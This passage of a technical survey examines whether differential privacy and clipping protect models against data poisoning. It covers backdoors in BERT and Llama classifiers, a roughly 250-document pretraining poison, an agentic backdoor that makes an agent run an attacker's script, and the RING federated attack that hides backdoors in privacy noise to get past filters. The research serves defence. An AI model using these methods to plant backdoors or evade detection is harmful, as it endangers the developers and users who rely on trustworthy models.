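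Xu and colleagues give an explanation similar to Hong and colleagues', which is that the model assigns a low probability to the wrong label paired with a trigger, so the poisoned examples produce unusually large gradients. They suggest that TREC is harder because its questions average only 11 words, so a two-word trigger makes up much of the text.

The protection appears suddenly as noise increases. For BERT on DBPedia, doubling the noise multiplier from 0.005 to 0.01 cut the attack's success rate from 99.2% to zero, while accuracy stayed at 99.1%. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can see only the accuracy, and so can't tell whether a model is protected. When clipping and noise were each too weak to stop the attack on BERT, combining them reduced the success rate, but only to between 31% and 45%.

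Xu and colleagues report no ε. At a noise multiplier of 0.005, which they used in two of the three combined runs, a single pass through the data gives an ε of about 20,000 by the rough Gaussian calculation. As in Hong and colleagues' experiments, something other than the privacy guarantee stopped these attacks. Slower learning may also explain some of the effect. Xu and colleagues tried clipping norms down to 10⁻⁷, and clipping that tight acts much like a lower learning rate. At a clipping norm of 10⁻⁶, training took 28.7 epochs on average, compared with 8.9 normally.

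They also tested a white-box attack, which used a trained model's gradients to find three-word triggers such as "unfunny, unfunny, unfunny". Similarly, clipping stopped the attack on IMDb and DBPedia at some setting, but no setting stopped it on TREC while keeping the model usefully accurate. These results are harder to interpret because a trigger chosen this way already fools a clean model to some extent, and the score doesn't subtract that effect. The attacker also didn't account for private training when choosing the trigger.

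The paper contains some errors. The main text says that clipping at 10⁻⁴ cut the attack's success rate on the convolutional DBPedia model to 0.8%, but the appendix gives 98.8% at that setting and 0.2% at 10⁻⁵. One white-box table gives identical rows of attack success rates for two different models. The overall pattern appears in enough models that these errors don't undermine it, but individual figures may be unreliable.

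### About 250 documents, whatever the size of the model

A large language model first learns from a very large collection of text, mostly from the web, in a stage called pretraining. Researchers had usually assumed that a poisoner needs to control a fixed share of that text, such as 0.1%. For a model with 13 billion weights trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), that share would be about 155,000 documents of the length used in the experiments below.

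Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the training data. They pretrained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the data at random. Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens, and was meant to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger.

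The attack was judged by how much adding the trigger to a prompt raised perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is. A rise of 50 means noticeably degraded text. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, although the largest models had read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-weight model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

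The same held for a backdoor that switches the model's language from English to German, and for fine-tuning, in which a developer further trains a finished model on a smaller set of examples. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, the attack needed about the same number of poisoned examples whether there were 1,000 or 100,000 clean ones. *The 'Sure' Trap* (Tan, Huang and Li, 2025) found a similar threshold of about 50 poisoned examples in fine-tuning sets of 1,000 to 10,000.

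However, the figure of 250 documents is for a simple behaviour, producing gibberish. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tried to make a command-line agent download and run an attacker's script whenever its input contained a certain kind of file path. They poisoned 0.1% of a 100-billion-token corpus, or about 100 million tokens. After ordinary clean fine-tuning, their largest model, with 4 billion weights, ran the script at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts. At 0.0005%, or about 500,000 tokens, the attack still worked sometimes. That is close to the 420,000 tokens in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents, so a similar amount of poison gives a reliable backdoor for gibberish but an unreliable one for a complicated action.

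A privacy bound suits an attack that needs a fixed number of poisoned documents, because group privacy depends on that number and not on the size of the data set. If attackers needed a fixed share of the corpus, the number would grow with the corpus and eventually become too large for any given ε to protect against. If 250 documents are enough at every scale, the number stays the same as the corpus grows. Each example also enters a smaller share of the batches, so the same noise gives a smaller ε, and the largest corpora should in principle be the easiest to protect.

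### The guarantee on VaultGemma

The best case to check is VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model that Google pretrained entirely with DP-SGD and released in September 2025. The technical report, *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025), gives a guarantee of ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. The protected unit is a sequence of 1,024 tokens. Google made these sequences by sampling documents and packing them together, so short documents may share a sequence and a long document is split across several.

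If each of 250 poisoned documents fits into one sequence, group privacy allows the attacker to multiply the probability of any outcome by e^(2 × 250) = e^500, or about 10^217. The δ term is also far above 1, so the inequality places no limit on the attacker's effect.

The bound stops being useful much earlier. As with the image backdoors at the same ε, protection against a behaviour that appears in 1% of clean runs effectively ends after two changes, in this case two changed sequences. From the thirteenth changed sequence onward, the bound no longer rules out an attack that always works.

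The bound weakens further when a poisoned document spans several sequences. Those used by Souly and colleagues averaged 1,680 tokens, so each would span two or three sequences, depending on where the cuts fall. A single document can therefore exhaust the range in which the bound is useful. All 250 would occupy about 660 sequences, giving a factor of roughly 10^573. Google also sampled some documents up to seven times, and the guarantee counts each copy separately, which could raise the number of sequences to about 4,600. Inserting a document may also shift the cuts in neighbouring documents, changing sequences that contain no poison.

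As with image models, the Gaussian calculation gives a tighter limit on the attacker's success than group privacy does. VaultGemma trained for 100,000 steps on batches of about 518,000 sequences, with a noise multiplier of 0.614. If its 13 trillion tokens make up about 12.7 billion sequences, each sequence entered a batch about four times. On these figures, the limit rises from 1% to above 50% after a few dozen changed sequences, compared with two under group privacy. The guarantee still covers fewer than 30 documents of average length.

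The noise is much smaller than the worst-case effect of the 660 poisoned sequences. These sequences would enter batches about 2,700 times. If their gradients all reached the clipping norm and pointed the same way, together they would push the model about 2,700 clipping norms in that direction. Over 100,000 steps, the noise in any one direction typically adds up to about 190 clipping norms. Real poisoned gradients are less well aligned, but a proof has to allow for perfect alignment.

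Holding an attack with 250 such documents below 50% would take very roughly six to eight times as much noise, if Google sampled each document once. That is far more feasible than the increases group privacy calls for, but it would probably lower VaultGemma's accuracy, which is already low. VaultGemma scores 39.1% on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, against 61.0% for Gemma 3 1B, a non-private model of the same size. On TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, it scores 11.2% against 39.8%. Google compares VaultGemma's performance to that of non-private models from about five years earlier.

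None of this is a flaw in Google's guarantee, which limits what the model can learn from any single training sequence. Sinha and McKenna (2025), in a blog post also titled *VaultGemma*, explain that the model essentially does not know a fact that occurs in only one training sequence, but can in general provide information that many sequences contain. A poisoner's attack consists of putting one such "fact", the link between trigger and behaviour, in many sequences.

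### A large model fine-tuned privately

One published experiment tests backdoors in a large language model trained with DP-SGD. Waheed and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B to classify snippets from film reviews as positive or negative. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains only small matrices added to them, so DP-SGD has far fewer weights to add noise to, much as with the frozen image network in Razmi and colleagues' tests.

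The attack inserted the meaningless token "cf" at a random place in some of the 67,349 training snippets and gave them the attacker's label. Waheed and colleagues ran every setting five times:

| Poisoned snippets | Undefended | DP-SGD, ε = 8 | DP-SGD, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 17.4% | 2.4% | 1.3% |
| 67 | 98.9% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| 673 | 99.95% | 54.7% | 50.2% |
| 3,367 | 100% | 97.3% | 98.6% |

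The defence reduced accuracy by at most two points at ε = 8 and by up to 7.6 points at ε = 1. It protected well against 67 poisoned snippets but not at all against 3,367, so testing only one of those poisoning rates would have led to the wrong conclusion.

Waheed and colleagues say that this pattern follows the group-privacy bound, since protection fades as the number of poisoned examples grows. The pattern matches the bound in direction but not in size. At ε = 1, the bound stops giving useful protection after a handful of poisoned examples, whereas the measured protection lasted to several hundred. The bound should also cover about eight times as many examples at ε = 1 as at ε = 8, yet the results in the two columns are almost the same. Most of the protection therefore probably came from something common to both settings. Clipping is the obvious candidate, although they did not test it alone.

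Their other explanation fits better. Clipping and noise suppress a few dozen poisoned examples because they are outliers, but several thousand produce gradients that all point the same way, so clipping each one does little to limit their combined effect.

They also tried ONION, a filter that deletes words a language model rates as out of place. It held attack success to about 8% at every poisoning rate and lowered accuracy by roughly two points, so it did far better than DP-SGD against heavy poisoning. But the trigger word "cf" is easy to detect. The file paths that Hu and colleagues used as triggers look like ordinary text, so the filter would probably leave them in.

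Private training made the attacker use at least ten times as many examples. That matters when a company fine-tunes on a small set of data from known suppliers, but it would matter much less when the training data comes from the open web. If the same tenfold increase applied to pretraining, the poisoner in Souly and colleagues' experiments would need 2,500 documents, which is still under 0.002% of the largest model's training data.

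### Attacks that steal data

Several other studies, which bear on poisoning only indirectly, have tested DP-SGD against attackers who try to extract a language model's training data. In *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (2025), the publisher of a model plants a backdoor that later makes the model repeat the data a customer fine-tuned it on. Fine-tuning with DP-SGD cut every measure of extraction by at least two thirds, even at ε = 100. DP-SGD was protecting the customer's own examples, so the result is little evidence of how it handles planted ones.

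*Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (2026) reports that DP-SGD at ε = 4 reduced the success rate of a similar attack from near-certain to zero, but also eliminated more than half of the model's improvement from fine-tuning. In this attack, the attacker supplies the model's code, which could switch DP-SGD off.

In Al Mamun, Doan and colleagues' *Loss Landscape Poisoning* (2026), the attacker plants training examples that make the model memorise a secret in someone else's record. DP-SGD stopped the model from producing the secret, but the attacker could still recover it by comparing the model's loss on many candidate answers. Testing only whether the model produces the secret would therefore miss this leak.

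### No test of private pretraining

No one appears to have published an experiment on poisoning the data of a language model pretrained with DP-SGD, at VaultGemma's scale or smaller. Any claim that private pretraining resists backdoors is therefore an extrapolation from text classifiers, image networks and one fine-tuned model.

The closest evidence concerns repeated text. Google tested about a million passages drawn at random from VaultGemma's training data and found that the model had memorised none of them. In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, Diwan, Wang and Alabi instead tested passages that occur at least five times in the Pile, a public collection of text. Given the first 50 tokens, VaultGemma completed the next 50 exactly in 7.6% of cases. The figure was 10.9% for Gemma 2 2B, a larger model trained with a similar recipe but without differential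 privacy, and 10.7% for Llama 3.2 1B.

Private training seems to have reduced memorisation of repeated text by about 30%, whereas it removed all detectable memorisation of randomly chosen text. Diwan and colleagues couldn't check how often each passage occurs in VaultGemma's training data, and a popular passage may appear on the web thousands of times. Learning a backdoor also differs from memorising a passage, because the poisoned documents vary and the model has to learn what they have in common. Still, the result suggests that a model can have a reasonably small ε for each sequence and learn a good deal from repeated text.

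VaultGemma's pretraining batches held half a million sequences, so a poisoned sequence would nearly always be the only one in its batch, and learning from the honest text might outweigh it. But Souly and colleagues suspect that a backdoor needs a certain number of successive training steps that include poison, and spreading poisoned documents thinly is an efficient way to supply those steps. Larger models may also be easier to poison. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, the same share of poison succeeded on 13.1% of prompts for a model with 0.6 billion weights, 51.9% for one with 1.7 billion and 92.7% for one with 4 billion, so a defence that works on a small model could fail on a large one.

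## Federated learning, where the noise can also hide the attacker

In federated learning, many participants train one model without sharing their data. A server sends the current model to a sample of participants, who train it on their own devices, such as phones or hospital computers, and send back only the change in the weights, called an update. The server averages the updates, applies the average to the model and starts another round. Google trains models for its phone keyboard this way.

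A malicious participant has more control than someone who plants text on the web. They can train on mislabelled data, multiply the resulting update by 100, or send any numbers they like. They also receive the new model whenever the server picks them, so they resemble the stronger attackers in the privacy audits.

### What the noise protects, and who adds it

A designer of private federated learning must choose what to protect and who adds the noise. Under example-level privacy, the data sets D and D′ in the definition differ in one training example, while under user-level privacy they differ in all of one participant's data. With central noise, participants send exact updates to a trusted server, which adds noise to the sum. With local noise, each participant adds noise before sending, so the server never learns anyone's exact update.

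Local noise reduces accuracy more than noise added by a trusted server. If one update can shift the sum by at most S, the server needs to add noise of standard deviation σS only once. If 100 participants each add that much to hide their own updates, the noise in the sum has ten times the standard deviation.

The usual user-level method applies the steps of DP-SGD to whole updates. With m participants in a round, the server computes

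new model = old model + (1/m) · [Σ clip(update, S) + N(0, σ²S²)].

Clipping each user's update directly limits a malicious participant's influence. Suppose 99 honest participants send updates of length 1 and an attacker sends one of length 100. Without clipping, the attacker has as much influence as everyone else combined. If updates are clipped to length S = 1, the attacker has no more influence than any other participant, however many examples they poisoned. Clipping each example's gradient sets no such limit, because someone with 1,000 examples can contribute 1,000 clipped gradients. Per-example clipping also happens on the participant's own device, where an attacker may be able to switch it off.

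### Early tests with very little noise

The first results were discouraging. In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018), Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues attacked a word-prediction model trained with user-level clipping and noise. The backdoor still worked if the attacker controlled at least 5% of the participants in a single round (50 of 1,000). Tighter clipping and stronger noise stopped it but greatly reduced the model's accuracy.

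Sun, Kairouz and colleagues were more optimistic in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019). On EMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters, clipping updates considerably limited the known backdoor attacks, and adding a little Gaussian noise helped further. The noise was too weak for a useful privacy guarantee, so the result agrees with what Hong and colleagues found for central training a year later. Sun and colleagues warned that an attacker who knew the clipping norm might design the most harmful update that fits within it, or spread the attack over several rounds.

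Naseri, Hayes and De Cristofaro (2020), in *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning*, repeated this experiment on more data sets and compared the weak noise with real privacy guarantees. These are some of their attack success rates:

| Data | Clipping only | Clipping and weak noise | Local noise, ε = 1.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit comments, first backdoor | 62% | 57% | 45% |
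| Reddit comments, second backdoor | 60% | 55% | 43% |
| Sentiment140 (tweets) | 43% | 35% | – |

The weak noise lowered the backdoors' success rate by only five to eight points more than clipping did. Local noise did better on the Reddit data, though the backdoors still worked more than 40% of the time. In another comparison, local noise at ε = 2.5 cut the success rate to 10%, compared with 14% for weak noise, but lowered the model's accuracy to 67%. Central noise also weakened backdoors in the tests.

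Some attacks hardly depend on large updates. *Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning by Rare Embeddings and Gradient Ensembling* (2022) used rare words as triggers and changed only the embeddings of those words. Clipping that preserved the model's accuracy barely reduced the backdoor's final success rate, and noise strong enough to noticeably harm the main task still left it at about 75%. Honest participants seldom use these words, so their updates do little to overwrite the backdoor. Jagielski and colleagues exploited a similar weakness when they planted examples in directions where clean data hardly vary.

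### How many malicious users a proof can cover

*Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning*, by Xie, Long and colleagues, provides certificates against any updates that k malicious users might send. Like the certificates for central training, these apply to an average over many training runs. Let p and q be the average confidence in the winning class and in the runner-up when every user is honest.

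As before, the prediction is safe if the winner's lowest possible confidence exceeds the runner-up's highest. With one malicious user, this means

p > e^(2ε) · q + (1 + e^ε) · δ.

For k users, Xie and colleagues replace ε and δ with their group-privacy values. Solving for k gives

k < (1/2ε) · ln[(p(e^ε − 1) + δ) / (q(e^ε − 1) + δ)].

The 2 appears because the attacker can lower the winner's confidence and raise the runner-up's at the same time.

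This formula covers very few users. One experiment divided MNIST's zeros and ones among 200 users and set δ to 0.0029. At ε = 0.63, even a model with p = 1 and q = 0 has a limit of 4.5, so the certificate covers at most four users, or 2%. With p = 0.97 and q = 0.03, it covers two. Xie and colleagues also certified up to about four users in their experiment at this ε.

A smaller ε doesn't always help, because the extra noise brings p and q closer together. On CIFAR-10 images of aeroplanes and birds, the certificates covered the most users at ε = 0.145, but the model was only 64% accurate at that setting, compared with 82% without noise and 50% for guessing. The certificates covered fewer users when participants held very different kinds of data, because the shared model was less accurate.

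User-level certificates cover far more poisoned examples than example-level ones. At an ε of about 0.4 on MNIST, Xie and colleagues certified about five malicious users under user-level privacy and 12 poisoned images under example-level privacy. They estimated that the five users held roughly 1,250 images in total, but MNIST has only about 12,700 zeros and ones, or 63 per user, so the total would be closer to 320. The comparison is also approximate because the example-level experiment had only ten users.

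Certification uses up privacy budget as well as computing time. Each additional model draws on the same private data, so 70 models at ε = 0.145 have a combined ε of about 10. With those 70 models, Xie and colleagues could certify CIFAR-10 predictions against up to about four malicious users, at a confidence level of only 80%.

### Certified and measured robustness

Xie and colleagues also extended Ma and colleagues' lower limit on the attacker's loss from poisoned examples to malicious users, and added an upper limit on how far an attack can backfire. With few malicious users, the measured loss was close to the proven minimum, but the gap widened as their number grew. Multiplying malicious updates by 50 or 100 made little difference because the server clipped them.

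The gap is easier to see in accuracy. On CIFAR-10 they tried a backdoor, label flipping and two attacks that optimise the malicious updates directly. The table gives the lowest accuracy under any of the four, with the private results at ε = 0.53:

| Malicious users | Certified accuracy | Measured accuracy, private | Measured accuracy, undefended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.8% | 86.5% | 65.5% |
| 3 | 11.5% | 86.7% | 58.1% |
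| 5 | 0% | 85.6% | 54.4% |
| 10 | 0% | 84.7% | 51.2% |

Ten malicious users among 200 reduced the undefended model's accuracy almost to chance, while the private model lost less than two percentage points from its clean accuracy of 86.5%. The proof no longer covered any prediction once five users were malicious.

These measurements probably overstate the protection. In the paper's settings, ε = 0.53 corresponds to only three rounds of training, starting from a network already trained on similar images, so the attackers had little time to do harm. Each private prediction was also an average over 100 models. Xie and colleagues calculated certified accuracy on clean images. If they also used clean images for measured accuracy, the table doesn't show how often the backdoor's trigger worked. None of the attacks was designed for private training.

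### Two malicious participants and local noise

Attacks designed for local noise have been much more successful. Wang, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Poisoning Robustness of Federated Learning under Local Differential Privacy*, studied indiscriminate poisoning, in which malicious participants push the model towards higher loss. With two malicious participants out of 20, they measured these error rates for a federated version of DP-SGD with local noise:

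| Data and model | No attack | Random updates | Attack that keeps clipping and noise | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small network | 5.2% | 30.9% | 84.7% | 88.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST, small network | 22.4% | 40.0% | 55.9% | 90.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 36.8% | 54.0% | 60.6% | 90.0% |

The strongest attack left all three models about as inaccurate as random guessing, which has an error rate of 90% with ten classes. The privacy guarantees were weak, with ε at 13 on the first two data sets and 85 on CIFAR-10. Two other ways of adding local noise did no better against the strongest attacks.

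Wang and colleagues then added two standard filters. Multi-Krum keeps the updates closest to the others, and the trimmed mean discards the highest and lowest values for each weight. Simple attacks often failed against Multi-Krum, but an attacker who could intercept honest updates and adapt to the filter raised the error rate above 60% under two of the three noise methods by controlling 15% of participants. Against the trimmed mean on MNIST, an attacker with the same share of participants raised it to as much as 90%.

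More noise made the attacks easier. At ε = 0.75, controlling 5% to 10% of participants was enough for a highly effective attack, even with a filter. The error rate also includes the harm that noise does without any attack, which may explain why this result seems to contradict the theory that a smaller ε gives more protection. With one noise method, training worked normally at ε = 0.674 but failed to converge at 0.673, so some of the models may already have been close to failure. As in Oprea and Jagielski's experiment, the choice of baseline affects how much of the damage to attribute to poison.

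### Updates that pass for noisy honest ones

Noise can also help an attacker avoid detection. *Your Privacy My Cloak*, by Li, Wang and colleagues, published in June 2026, tested this with backdoors and example-level local noise. When malicious participants followed the privacy protocol, the noise weakened their backdoor but also made their updates hard to tell from honest ones. When they skipped the noise, the backdoor worked almost every time if no filter was used, but several filters could detect it.

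Their attack, RING, combines the advantages of both. Malicious participants coordinate their updates so that each one looks like an honest update with noise, but the disguise cancels out when the server averages them. The experiments had 120 participants, with 30 in each round, of whom six were malicious. Half of each malicious participant's data carried the backdoor. These are the success rates on MNIST at ε = 5:

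| Filter | Attackers add the noise | Attackers skip the noise | RING |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.6% | 99.95% | 99.98% |
| DeepSight | 95.6% | 10.7% | 99.99% |
| Krum | 77.5% | 99.99% | 100% |
| Flame | 69.3% | 11.4% | 99.99% |
| MESAS | 79.6% | 99.8% | 98.1% |
| FreqFed | 12.1% | 100% | 100% |
| FLShield | 82.2% | 91.9% | 99.96% |

Across MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Sentiment140, RING succeeded 90.3% of the time on average against the six filters. Attackers who added the noise averaged 57.5%, and those who skipped it averaged 51.9%. The Sentiment140 results are less informative because the models classified only about 55% to 65% of tweets correctly, and guessing would give 50%.

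Even without RING or a filter, private training did little to stop the backdoor at ε = 5. At ε = 1, attackers who added the noise still succeeded 77% of the time. A fifth of participants were malicious and half of their data was poisoned, so about a tenth of all training examples carried the backdoor. That was too much poison for clipping to counter, as was also the case when Waheed and colleagues poisoned thousands of film-review snippets.

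Noise can hide a backdoor without stopping it because a network has so many weights. Suppose, for example, that a network has a million weights and a participant trains on a batch of 50 examples with σ = 1. The clipped gradients add up to a length of at most 50C. The noise has a standard deviation of C in every coordinate, so its total length is about 1,000C, but its typical size in any one direction is C. A filter that compares whole updates therefore measures almost only noise, while in the direction the backdoor uses, the poison can be 50 times as strong as the noise.

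Li and colleagues found this pattern when they compared updates in pairs. Without noise, malicious updates were much more similar to each other than to honest ones. With noise, the updates in nearly every pair were about the same distance apart and pointed in unrelated directions.

Some filters accepted the attacker's updates more often than honest ones. In the MNIST test, Krum kept 97% of RING's updates and only 42% of honest ones, probably because RING's updates have slightly less noise and so lie closer to all the others. A defender might try to use this difference to detect RING, but Li and colleagues found that it faded when they distributed the data differently among participants.

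RING also has limits. Weakening the privacy guarantee on MNIST to ε = 10 lowered its success rate against Krum, Flame and FreqFed to between 11% and 14%, because there was less noise to hide behind. With only two malicious participants per round, MESAS reduced RING's success rate on MNIST to 4%. When the server chose participants at random, RING succeeded at least 81% of the time if 10% of participants were malicious, but less often and less consistently if 5% were.

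### Outside the proof and beyond its range

None of these attacks breaks a proven bound. Xie and colleagues' example-level certificate assumes that malicious participants alter their data but still run the private training code correctly. RING and the strongest attacks in Wang and colleagues' tests violate that assumption. The privacy guarantee for honest participants still holds, but it does not limit what a participant who ignores the protocol can send.

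Even if the attackers had followed the protocol, group privacy would not have given a useful bound on their influence, because at ε = 5 a single poisoned example makes the bound too loose for a behaviour that appears in 1% of clean runs.

User-level privacy with central noise closes the loophole because the server clips the updates and adds the noise itself, leaving no local noise for RING to imitate. Its bound holds for every possible update, including coordinated ones, but at realistic settings it covers only a few malicious users. RING's experiments had about 24 among 120 participants, which is too many for the bound to cover even with a much simpler attack.

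Combining local and central noise works badly. When Li and colleagues added central noise on top of local noise on MNIST, RING's success rate fell from 99.9% to 42.5%, but accuracy also fell, from 88.2% to 11.2%, which is about the level of guessing. Honest updates received noise twice, while the noise disguising RING's updates still cancelled out.

Clipping noisy updates at the server has a similar problem. In the example with a million weights, an honest update has a length of about 1,000C, nearly all of it noise, so the server can't clip much below that without shrinking honest updates too. An attacker who adds no noise could then push the model up to 1,000C in a harmful direction, 20 times as far as an honest participant's gradients could.

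Participants who don't trust the server can use secure aggregation instead, a cryptographic method that reveals only the sum of the updates. They need less local noise, but the server can no longer inspect or clip individual updates, so filters such as Krum stop working. To enforce clipping, each participant would have to prove cryptographically that their update is within the clipping norm. Sun and colleagues noted in 2019 that such proofs exist, but that making them efficient enough was still an open problem.

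## What could explain the gap

With ten malicious users among 200, Xie and colleagues' private model lost almost no accuracy, although their proof guaranteed none of its predictions once five users were malicious. The tests on images and text show similar mismatches. Five explanations are plausible. The proofs may allow for an attacker far stronger than any poisoner. They may leave out how reliable the model is on clean data. Clipping may give protection that the privacy guarantee doesn't include. Private models may learn rare patterns late or never, including planted ones. Part of the gap may also come from weak attacks, or from models so inaccurate that they haven't learned anything, including the trigger. All five explanations can be true together, but they lead to different predictions.

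### An attacker no poisoner can match

The proof for DP-SGD assumes an attacker who can set gradients and see every update. If this assumption explains the gap, taking those powers away should lower the measured ε, and it did in the privacy audits. At a stated ε of 4, the measured value was 3.6 for the strongest attacker and 0.31 for the weakest. Control of the starting weights also matters. When the attacker didn't have it, Annamalai and De Cristofaro's measurements at a stated ε of 10 fell from 6.48 to 3.41 on MNIST and from 4.96 to 0.69 on CIFAR-10.

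In a real batch, the gradients of other examples also help to hide the planted example's gradient, but the proof accounts only for the Gaussian noise. Nasr and colleagues thought in 2021 that accounting for this "intrinsic noise" in the proof might give much tighter guarantees, but said that even defining it was difficult. A planted input also affects training only through the gradients the network computes from it. *Beyond Membership* (2025) found that audits with planted inputs became less effective later in training, especially when each example seldom entered a batch. For a network trained from scratch, these audits gave weaker results than audits with crafted gradients.

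Better accounting can't remove this pessimism. *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* (Ertan and van Dijk, 2026) proves that, in one pass through shuffled data in M steps, an observer of every update can tell the two data sets apart fairly well unless σ is at least 1/√(2 ln M). For CIFAR-10 in batches of 128, M is 390 and the threshold is 0.29. Below it, the observer can keep both false alarms and misses down to about 28%. A million steps would lower the threshold only to 0.19. Hong and colleagues used σ = 0.01 in one of their successful runs, so no proof against this observer could have given that run a strong guarantee. Ertan and van Dijk attribute the limit to the assumed attacker rather than to DP-SGD itself.

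The obvious remedy is to prove a stronger guarantee against an attacker who sees only the finished model. *It's Our Loss* (2024) and Steinke and colleagues' artificial construction both rule this out for non-convex models in general, though it may be possible for natural error functions. *Tighter Privacy Auditing of DP-SGD in the Hidden State Threat Model* (2024) found strong evidence that hiding the intermediate models helps when batches are small relative to the noise, though less than in convex problems. It found no benefit when batches are large.

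But the missing powers don't seem to explain every case. Annamalai and De Cristofaro also audited a network pretrained on ImageNet-32, with only the last layer trained privately on CIFAR-10. Using one planted image, ordinary starting weights and only the finished model, they measured an ε of 7.69 against a stated 10. So in this setting, someone who can only plant data can leave nearly as detectable a trace as the attacker in the proof. Yet Razmi and colleagues' backdoor, which used about 500 poisoned images, failed against a similar frozen network. The comparison is loose, because their ε was 2 and they trained two layers, but it suggests that the poisoner lacked a way to turn a detectable change into the desired wrong answer.

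### How reliable the model is to begin with

Group privacy multiplies the chance of failure by at most e^ε for each poisoned example, so it matters a great deal where that chance starts. Suppose training on clean data fails with probability β, and δ is negligible. With k poisoned examples, training fails with probability at most β · e^(kε), which is below 1 as long as

k < ln(1/β)/ε.

At ε = 1, the stop-sign example's failure rate of 1% without poisoning keeps the bound on failure below 100% for up to four poisoned examples. A rate of one in a million does so for up to 13, and a rate of 10^(−100) for up to 230. A bound that uses only ε ignores this initial failure rate, but certificates account for it through the leading class's share of the vote.

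*Privacy Induces Robustness* (Georgiev and Hopkins, 2022) turns the argument into a general theorem. Its proof changes the data one example at a time, as in the proof of group privacy, and shows that the failure probability after k changes is at most about e^(kε) · (β + kδ), where β is the failure probability on clean data. If a fixed fraction of the n examples is poisoned, k grows in proportion to n, so the guarantee requires β to shrink exponentially as n grows and δ to be zero or exponentially small.

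Some private estimators are that reliable. Estimating the centre of a Gaussian cloud in d dimensions to within a distance α takes on the order of (d + ln(1/β))/α² examples, plus privacy terms of a similar form. Because ln(1/β) is added to d rather than multiplied by it, every example beyond the first d/α² or so reduces β by a constant factor. An estimator with plenty of data therefore reaches an exponentially small β and, by the theorem, withstands a constant fraction of corrupted examples. Some faster algorithms for a related problem need a number of examples that is multiplied by ln(1/β), and the theorem doesn't guarantee them this robustness, even at the same ε. A designer can't simply run an unreliable algorithm many times to make it reliable, because each run uses up privacy budget.

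For most private estimators, the argument guarantees much less robustness. Asi, Ullman and Zakynthinou (2023), in *From Robustness to Privacy and Back*, point out that researchers usually study settings where 1/ε is a tiny fraction of the data set. They show that, for problems with few dimensions, the best ε-private estimator has essentially the same error as the best estimator that is robust to about 1/ε corrupted examples. *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (2024) also notes that robust estimators tolerate a constant fraction of bad points, but only when the rest of the data is well behaved, while privacy concerns a constant number of points and has to hold for every data set.

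Georgiev and Hopkins' theorem applies to any private algorithm, including one that trains neural networks, but there is no proof that DP-SGD is reliable enough. Covering 500 poisoned images at ε = 1 would require a failure probability β below e^(−500), or about 10^(−217), which no experiment can establish. A thousand runs on clean data without a failure would show, at 95% confidence, only that β is below 0.3%, which covers five poisoned examples. A proof would have to analyse the training of a non-convex network precisely enough to show that failures are as rare as the theorem requires.

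The usual δ is also an obstacle, because at δ = 10⁻⁵ and ε = 1 the δ term alone exceeds 1 at the tenth poisoned example. The Gaussian calculation from the chapter on certificates has no fixed δ, but it requires even more reliability. Each poisoned example shifts the curve by 0.268 standard deviations, so 500 examples shift it by 134, and β would have to be around 10^(−3,900).

If reliability explains the gap, the inputs that a private model nearly always gets right should be the hardest to poison. Oprea and Jagielski's correlation fits this, since the points easiest to poison were also those that private models most often misclassified. Waheed and colleagues' nearly identical results at ε = 8 and ε = 1 fit this explanation badly but don't contradict it, because the formula gives only a minimum.

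### What clipping limits without noise

Let each example enter a batch with probability γ, and let training run for T steps. A batch contains γk of the k poisoned examples on average, and each adds a gradient no longer than C. Over the whole run, the poison therefore adds at most about γkTC to the summed gradients. The noise has standard deviation σC in any one direction at each step. Independent noise grows with the square root of the number of steps, so it accumulates to σC√T. The ratio of the two is

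γkTC / (σC√T) = γk√T/σ.

The clipping norm cancels out of this ratio. Unless σ is small, the ratio is roughly the kμ of the Gaussian calculation, so it governs the proven bound. As σ goes to zero, the ratio grows without limit and the bound no longer guarantees anything. But the poison can add at most γkTC, which doesn't depend on σ, so this limit holds even when the trainer removes the noise.

With 50,000 training images, batches of 500, 4,000 steps and σ = 2, one poisoned image can push the model by at most 40C in total. The accumulated noise is about 126C, so it hides that push reasonably well. Five hundred poisoned images can push the model by 20,000C, about 160 times the noise, and there is no useful bound on their effect. Clipping still limits those 500 images to 1% of the total push available to the whole training set. Without clipping, they would have about a third of it if their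 gradients were 50 times as long as those of the clean images.

To update the weights, the trainer divides each sum by the expected batch size, γN for a training set of N examples, and multiplies it by a step size η. The poison's direct contribution to the weights is then at most ηTC · k/N. For a fixed number of steps, this cap depends on the share of the data that is poisoned, while the privacy bound depends on the number of poisoned examples. This difference alone could produce a very large gap on a big data set.

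However, a cap on each step does not bound the final prediction. The calculation counts only the poisoned examples' gradients, but once these have moved the weights, the clean examples produce different gradients too. In a convex model, the clean gradients tend to pull the weights back towards the same minimum. In a deep network, a small early change can lead training towards a different minimum, and the clean gradients may then move the model further away. Even a small final change in the weights can alter the prediction for an input near the decision boundary. Sosnin and colleagues' method tracks these indirect effects through training.

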